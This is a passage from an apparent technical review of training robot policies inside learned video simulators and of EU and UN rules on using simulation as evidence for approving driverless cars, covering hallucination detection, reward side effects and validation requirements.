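| Update, but no starts near the critical moment | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
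| Full WoVR | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

The second and third versions show that 1,000 more attempts by the original policy added only 1.7 points, while the same number by the improved policy added 6.7. This fits the theory, because the simulator needs to be accurate for what the policy does now. Before the update, success in the simulator kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, but the gap narrowed afterwards. Starting near the critical moment added 2.8 points. However, most of the improvement over the original policy came from training in the simulator without the update.

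WoVR also raised success rates on real robots, from 51.1% to 80.0% across three tasks with a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% with the less precise AgileX Piper arm. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a simulator without these safeguards, reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper. It uses a different simulator, so the safeguards may not account for the whole difference.

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used WoVR's simulator without the update and added a detector for unreliable video. To train the detector, they generated short clips from recorded actions and compared them with the real recordings. They combined differences in appearance, depth and motion with a measure of picture quality to give a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The detector learned to estimate this score without seeing the real recording, so it can check rollouts that have never been carried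 out in the real world.

Training then reduces the reward for suspicious clips:

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $H$ is the average hallucination score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reduction. The method resembles the uncertainty penalties used in offline reinforcement learning, but it scales the reward down instead of subtracting from it.

The effect depends heavily on $\alpha$. Suppose a group of four attempts contains one genuine success with a hallucination score of 0.1, one false success with a score of 0.9, and two failures. With $\alpha=0.3$, the rewards are 0.97, 0.73, 0 and 0. Their average is about 0.43, so the false success is above average and training reinforces it. With $\alpha=1$, the rewards are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. The false success is now below the average of 0.25, so training discourages it.

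A high $\alpha$ also has a drawback, because it reduces the reward for useful rollouts with minor visual faults. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same dilemma for methods that filter simulated experience, where a strict threshold discards useful rollouts and a loose one lets in situations that the simulator can't predict.

Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the detector, using $\alpha=0.3$ for all three groups of LIBERO tasks.

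| Task group | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The detector lowered success on the Goal tasks, where rollouts contained more severe hallucinations. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 brought success on these tasks to 66.2%. A developer would therefore have to tune $\alpha$ for each kind of task, which again requires tests outside the simulator.

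On a real G1 robot, success at putting a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand rose from 67.5% to 80.0%, a difference of 5 successes in 40 attempts, which could easily be chance. WoVR without the update reached 72.5%.

The detector performed well in a small test of 50 clips, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated. Given one random hallucinated clip and one random clip from the rest, it scores the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time. Hallucinated clips tended to have better picture quality than the others, so poor quality alone was a misleading sign of hallucination.

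Success rates from the two projects are not directly comparable. Without the simulator update, WoVR scored 77.2% on the Object tasks in Jiang and colleagues' tests, but 49.6% when Chen and colleagues reproduced it with their own training schedule. That gap is larger than the effect of any safeguard in either study.

### Benefits of simulated experience

A policy can improve more by practising in a simulator than by training directly on the same number of attempts used to build and update that simulator. Jiang and colleagues had one version of their policy make 2,500 attempts in LIBERO and trained it directly on the results. Its average success rate across four groups of tasks rose from 40.5% to 44.6%. WoVR used the same number of attempts to build and update its simulator, then trained the policy inside it, and reached 69.5%. The simulator can generate as many further attempts as the available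 computing power allows.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit in the game Minecraft. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned from existing recordings and practised only inside a learned simulator. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the real game without having practised there. It did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had 100 times as much data, and better than agents that only copied the recorded actions. Tricks that worked only in the simulator would not have helped, because the agent had to succeed in the real game. However, a game world is more uniform than a kitchen, and mistakes there harm nobody.

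People can also use a simulator to record demonstrations. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, had people control a simulated robot with a keyboard or a hand-held device while the simulator generated the camera images. In one task, a person appears to grasp a mug on screen and put it on a plate, although the table in front of them is empty. The team then trained policies on either 100 simulated demonstrations or 100 real ones and tested the policies on a real robot.

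Diffusion Policy earned an average of 87.9% of the possible points when trained on simulated demonstrations and 90.3% when trained on real ones. ACT, another policy that learns by imitation, scored 76.2% and 73.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data are of similar quality. That conclusion is less convincing for π0.5, a larger general-purpose policy, which scored 73.1% with simulated demonstrations and 88.8% with real ones. Each single-task result comes from only ten trials, so small differences are unreliable.

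These good results may be partly due to human demonstrations. A person showing how to pick up a mug moves as they would in reality, rather than searching for high scores as a reinforcement learning algorithm does, and can discard an attempt in which the mug jumps. Smaller errors, such as a simulated grip that holds slightly too easily, could still go unnoticed.

The simulator also requires a real robot. For each task, one person first spent around six hours collecting about 600 recordings of the robot handling the objects. The method therefore saves the most effort when people need many more than the 100 demonstrations in this test, or when they have no access to the robot.

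### Synthetic training videos

Researchers can also train a policy without a demonstrator, using movements estimated from generated videos. Nobody checks each movement by trying it, so errors in the videos can enter the training data.

Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WFM-Eval*, measured one such error, invented and missing objects. They gave five generators the first image and the instruction from recordings of two kinds of robot, the GR1 humanoid and the two-armed AgiBot. A vision-language model located each object in the real and generated videos, and a program looked for differences, such as a cup that appears from nowhere or jumps across the table. The severity score is

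$$\text{HSS}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_{e} w(e)}{MK}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of frames, $K$ is the number of tracked objects, and $w(e)$ is the weight of error $e$. The appearance of an invented object has a weight of 10, a disappearance 8, a sudden jump 5 and a gradual drift 3. Lower scores are better. A 100-frame video with three tracked objects, ten appearances and five jumps would score $125/300$, or 0.42.

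| Generator | GR1 score | GR1 rank | AgiBot score | AgiBot rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Predict2 | 0.396 | 1 | 0.699 | 5 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.436 | 2 | 0.630 | 2 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.482 | 3 | 0.596 | 1 |
| Cosmos Predict2.5 | 0.501 | 4 | 0.682 | 4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.518 | 5 | 0.661 | 3 |

Predict2 was the best generator for the GR1 robot but the worst for the AgiBot robot, where it made the most severe object errors. A developer who relied on its GR1 score to choose a generator for AgiBot training videos would therefore have chosen the worst one. Newer versions are not necessarily better, as Predict2.5 invented objects more often than Predict2 on GR1.

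An AI judge could in principle remove the bad videos before training. Khose and colleagues tested several judges on 468 videos that people had marked as showing a completed task or a failed one. The best, Kimi-K2.5, agreed with people 74.4% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of completed tasks it found with the share of its "completed" verdicts that were right, was 69.5%. Some other judges accepted too many failures, one rejected too many successes, and combining the judges' verdicts did not solve the problem. A filter of this quality would let many failed attempts into the training data as examples to copy.

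The study also offers weak evidence linking invented objects to worse robot policies. In LIBERO, a policy based on Predict2 succeeded in 95.45% of attempts and one based on Predict2.5 in 86.70%. Both policies were the video models themselves, adapted to predict a robot's actions and trained on LIBERO demonstrations rather than on the faulty videos. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it agrees with the ranking on GR1 but not with the one on AgiBot. It suggests that Predict2 is a better starting point for a policy but doesn't show that invented objects are the reason.

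### From failed tasks to unsafe habits

The studies on real robots report how often a task succeeds. Zhou and colleagues' results show that correcting a simulator's errors can greatly improve a policy trained in it, and Yin and colleagues found that training in a poor simulator reduced success. We can only infer from these results and from the theory that robots will also learn unsafe habits. No study seems to have measured injuries, damage or near misses on real hardware before and after training in a video simulator.

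Success rates are a poor substitute for such measurements because they don't show whether the robot acted safely. A robot that closes its gripper on empty air fails harmlessly, while one that brushes past someone's face at full speed can still count as a success if it delivers the cup.

*CriticHack* (2026) comes closest to measuring a harmful side effect, although the fault was in the reward, not a video simulator. A robot policy learned to open a particular drawer using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from a correct signal that the task was complete, only success rose. A second reward model produced the same side effect, which also appeared on a physical robot.

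A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. If the drawers had held different patients' medicines, the robot would have become more dangerous as it became more useful. The video simulators discussed here often rely on similar reward models, so a policy trained in one could learn this kind of habit even if every predicted image were correct.

Some unsafe habits would also be harder to notice than the exploits researchers have found so far. A policy that waits for a box to fly into its hand fails at once on a real robot. A robot that had learned to brake too late on wet floors would work well on most days, but it would encounter wet floors in real use. The finding that many exploits do little damage on hardware is less reassuring about such errors.

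Researchers could look for such habits in trials they already run. Zhou and colleagues, for example, ran 200 trials for each simulator and could also have recorded how hard the gripper pressed, how fast it moved near a dummy hand and how often it knocked something over. Comparing these figures for policies trained in the original and the repaired simulator would show whether the repair made the robot safer as well as more successful.

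## Use by driving and robotics companies, and rules on trusting simulation

Driving companies now use video simulators to test cars meant for public roads. The companies' announcements give far more detail about what the simulators can generate than about how accurate the results are.

### Waymo and Wayve

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The company built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further for driving. The model generates camera images and simulated readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can specify the car's movements, place other road users, set traffic lights, or use text to request changes such as snowfall or dusk.

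The simulator's main attraction is that it can generate events that cars rarely record, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. Waymo says most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road data, while Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Engineers can also alter a past drive to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. Methods that reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D produce broken images when the new route differs too much from the original, but Waymo reports that its simulator stays realistic and consistent in such cases.

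The announcement contains no accuracy figures. Realistic video is not enough to answer the question about giving way, because the answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted. If simulated drivers brake about twice as hard as real ones, as they did in World Engine, going ahead will look safer than it is. The generated lidar adds little independent confirmation, because the same model produces the video and the lidar and can put a car in the same wrong place in both.

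Waymo is unusually well placed to provide better evidence. Its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, so it could replay real near misses in the simulator and publish how often the simulated outcome matched the real one. It may already make this comparison internally, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement.

The British company Wayve launched its simulator, GAIA-3, in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) describes it as a way to test driving software on hazards that are too rare or dangerous to reproduce on the road and too complex for a test track. According to EVMagz, GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, and was trained on about ten times as much data. Engineers use it to create "what-if" versions of dangerous situations and to check how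 the software performs with a different vehicle or in changed visual conditions.

EVMagz also reports that GAIA-3 aligned better with real driving in early internal tests, and mentions DriveSafeSim, a project with the University of Warwick on formal safety evaluation. Outsiders can't repeat the internal tests. A university partner could provide a more independent check if it can choose the test cases and publish unfavourable results.

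A simulator may also share the weaknesses of the driving software it tests. *GAIA-2* (2025), the technical report on the earlier model, describes a simulator that can take internal activity from a company's driving model as input. If the driving model fails to detect a cyclist, a scene generated from that activity may leave out the cyclist too. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one foundation model that supports the driving software, the simulation and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving. If this model were poor at recognising people lying in the road, all three could fail on the same case. Waymo's newer simulator is built on Genie 3, which may reduce this risk because Genie 3 was trained on other videos.

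### Robotics companies

1X and Google DeepMind have published more direct comparisons between simulation and reality. Both companies ran their own tests, and the results are more useful for choosing between policies than for estimating how often a robot will injure someone.

*ReWorld* (January 2026) warns that people may mistake generated robot videos for proof of competence. A generated clip of a humanoid emptying a dishwasher shows only that the model can make such a video, even if the robot looks just like the one on sale. To judge the robot, a customer would need to see real recordings and know how many attempts failed.

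### When simulation counts as evidence

In the European Union, a driverless car needs approval from a public authority. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how a manufacturer can use virtual tests to support its application. The manufacturer has to show what the simulator can do and how accurately it matches real data. It also has to show that the simulator's programs work correctly, that its users have the right training, and that it suits the car and conditions in question. This assessment determines the situations in which the simulator's output may count towards approval.

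The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March but left the part on simulators unchanged. It makes unlimited sales possible only for cars that park themselves. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the rules as two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* says Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal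 for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to adopt all or part of the technical regulation into its national law.

The UN approach centres on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence must come from virtual tests, test tracks and real roads. A late change summarised by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by London of rFpro, adds that the draft called for error estimates and an explanation of any differences from reality. rFpro sells driving simulators and benefits from such rules.

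Meeting these requirements does not show that a car is safe in general. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that approving a simulator supports only a limited assessment and does not establish that the car will recognise objects reliably or drive safely in every condition.

### How a video simulator would fare

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that existing procedures all assume a physics-based simulator and that nobody has applied them to a generative one. The EU rules are meant to be general enough for different kinds of simulator, so they don't exclude video models, but they don't explain how to assess them. Any judgment about how a video model would fare under each requirement is therefore analysis rather than established practice.

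Record-keeping should be one of the easier requirements. The manufacturer must store every simulator version that produced evidence for approval and be able to trace each result to its version and settings. A company that runs its own model can do this. It is harder with a rented model, which the provider may change while keeping the same name, as the fall in Sora 2's physics score suggests. The manufacturer must also explain why it trusts anything supplied by another organisation, which would include a general video model used as a starting point.

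The EU rules also require that a simulator with random elements can repeat a run exactly. A video generator can usually do this if engineers save its version, random starting noise, inputs and settings. Saving these also makes it harder to generate ten versions of a dangerous crossing and submit only the one in which the car stops in time. *WM-Cov* (2026), which proposes a way to judge whether driving simulations cover enough situations, warns that claims of having tested enough become weak if nobody can tell which prompt, random seed, route and driving software produced a result.

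The conditions in which a video simulator works are much harder to state than those for a physics-based simulator, whose manufacturer can list the speeds, road surfaces and weather conditions for which it has checked the equations. A video model's limits depend on its training data, and Oefinger and colleagues describe them as statistical rather than designed. They would require a simulator to detect unfamiliar situations and refuse to give a result, but acknowledge that no general method for this exists yet.

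The EU rules also require enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator will behave the same way in other scenarios. Kang and colleagues' results give little reason to assume this of video generators, since the ones they tested made much larger errors outside the training range. A company could check a simulator's predictions for wet roads by driving on wet roads, but checking its predictions for a tornado this way would be very difficult. Video simulators are attractive because they can generate such rare events, but these simulations are often the hardest to use as evidence.

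Checking a video model's program would reveal less than checking a physics engine's, because a video model contains no formula for friction that an engineer could inspect. The EU rules call for tests of the code, estimates of numerical error and, where possible, comparisons with exact solutions. These checks are meant to give some assurance about inputs that nobody can test. Engineers can still change a video model's inputs slightly, for example by making a pedestrian's coat darker, and look for sudden changes in the outcome. This can expose errors in the situations they try but gives no guarantee about other situations.

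### Comparing the simulator with real driving

Validation against real-world data is the requirement most similar to the tests on robots. The manufacturer chooses measurements such as speed, time to collision or the moment braking starts, sets limits on how much they can differ between simulation and reality, and shows that the simulator stays within those limits.

Oefinger and colleagues tried part of such a validation on Vista and another openly available driving simulator, Epona. They gave each simulator 400 cases covering eight types of manoeuvre, each with an image and a path for the car to follow. A separate program then estimated the car's path from the generated video.

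| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video in appearance and motion (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest rollout with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more like real ones, but Epona followed the commands better. Two models are too few to show whether this pattern is common, though it agrees with other evidence that realistic video is a poor guide to accuracy. The limit of 1.8 metres is half the width of a US motorway lane. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 22 metres in 1.6 seconds and 44 metres in 3.2 seconds, so neither simulator could stay within that limit for the whole of an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre.

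Some of the error comes from the measuring program, which was off by 0.77 metres on average even with real videos. The test also covers only the car's own path, not how other road users react. Both are research simulators, so the figures don't show how well Waymo's or Wayve's would do.

A manufacturer could test the effect on its driving software more directly by replaying recorded near misses in the simulator and comparing when the software starts to brake. If braking starts 0.4 seconds earlier in the simulated version, a car travelling at 50 km/h has an extra 5.6 metres to stop in the simulator. This comparison ignores harmless differences, such as the shape of a cloud.

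When the two versions differ, the cause may be hard to find. The EU rules allow a manufacturer to validate sensors, surroundings and vehicle dynamics separately, but a video model generates the surroundings and the camera's view in a single process. If the software brakes late for a simulated pedestrian, the pedestrian may have moved wrongly, the image may have been unclear, or the software may be at fault. Oefinger and colleagues would require a way to tell the simulator's failures from the software's, but they note that the real failure data this requires are scarce.

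Their highest level requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. As with robots, a high correlation would not be enough to justify approval, because it doesn't show how often each system crashes. They also go too far in calling the gap between a generative simulator and reality immeasurable. Choromanski and colleagues measured it for robots by rebuilding edited scenes with real objects, and researchers could measure it for some driving scenes by using dummies on a test track.

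### Safety margins and missing dangers

The EU rules require the manufacturer to estimate how uncertain the simulator's results are and add safety margins where necessary. If tests show that a simulator misplaces other cars by up to one metre, the manufacturer could require an extra metre of clearance in every simulated pass. This margin can't compensate for a van that disappears just before a crash, as one did in Vista.

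Running the same scene many times shows how much the simulator's predictions vary, but it can miss errors in what the simulator has learned. A pedestrian might step into the road in 30 of 100 runs, for example. But if the simulator has learned that pedestrians always wait, they may wait in all 100 runs, and the result will look certain. The EU rules call for manufacturers to distinguish natural variation from uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge, and current video models are poor at estimating that uncertainty.

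The authority may also carry out physical tests of the complete simulation system. For a video simulator, this may be the most useful part of the procedure, because the authority could stage situations that the company didn't choose and compare the results with the simulator's predictions. Sidley reports that the UN draft similarly lets authorities require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

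An authority would lose some of this independence if it also ran its checks in the simulator. A European Commission proposal on the draft UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's results, as long as the tests stay within the simulator's scope and capability. If the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, a pedestrian the simulator wrongly omits could be missing from both the manufacturer's tests and the authority's.

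### Counting the situations tested

UN Regulation 185 requires the combined tests to cover a reasonable range of the conditions a car can be expected to meet, including those at and beyond the limits of its intended use. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring this coverage, says that miles driven are not enough. It also reads the rules as allowing one kind of test to fill gaps left by another, so a company could use simulation for crashes too dangerous to stage.

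A manufacturer using a video simulator could easily overcount its tests, because a video may not show the situation the prompt asked for. In Lai and colleagues' accident tests, Veo 3.1 showed both the right scene and the dangerous action in only 57% of cases, so counting prompts would have greatly overstated what had been tested. The share for driving could be quite different. A manufacturer would have to check what each video shows and avoid counting near-identical videos as separate tests.

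These questions may soon matter for other vehicle rules too. GlobalAutoRegs reports UN discussions about allowing virtual tests in those rules as an optional alternative to physical ones, including a British and European proposal based on Regulation 185. The driving rules do not cover robots in homes or care homes, where a company may have much less recorded experience to validate a simulator against.

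### Tampering

Someone with access to a simulator's training data or inputs could also deliberately distort its predictions. Corrupted training data might make certain dangers look harmless in every later test, while a corrupted input might change a single prediction. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of interference in other AI systems, including image generators and object-recognition programs. This suggests that a simulator used for safety tests could be vulnerable too, but the demonstrations do not show how easy it would be to change a real approval decision.

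The EU's record-keeping requirements would help investigators trace the source of a corrupted result. Ordinary validation could still miss tampering that affected only rare situations, since the simulator would match reality in all the others. Possible safeguards include restricting who can change the data and letting an independent team keep some real recordings secret for testing. These measures would also help catch accidental errors, which can distort safety test results just as badly.
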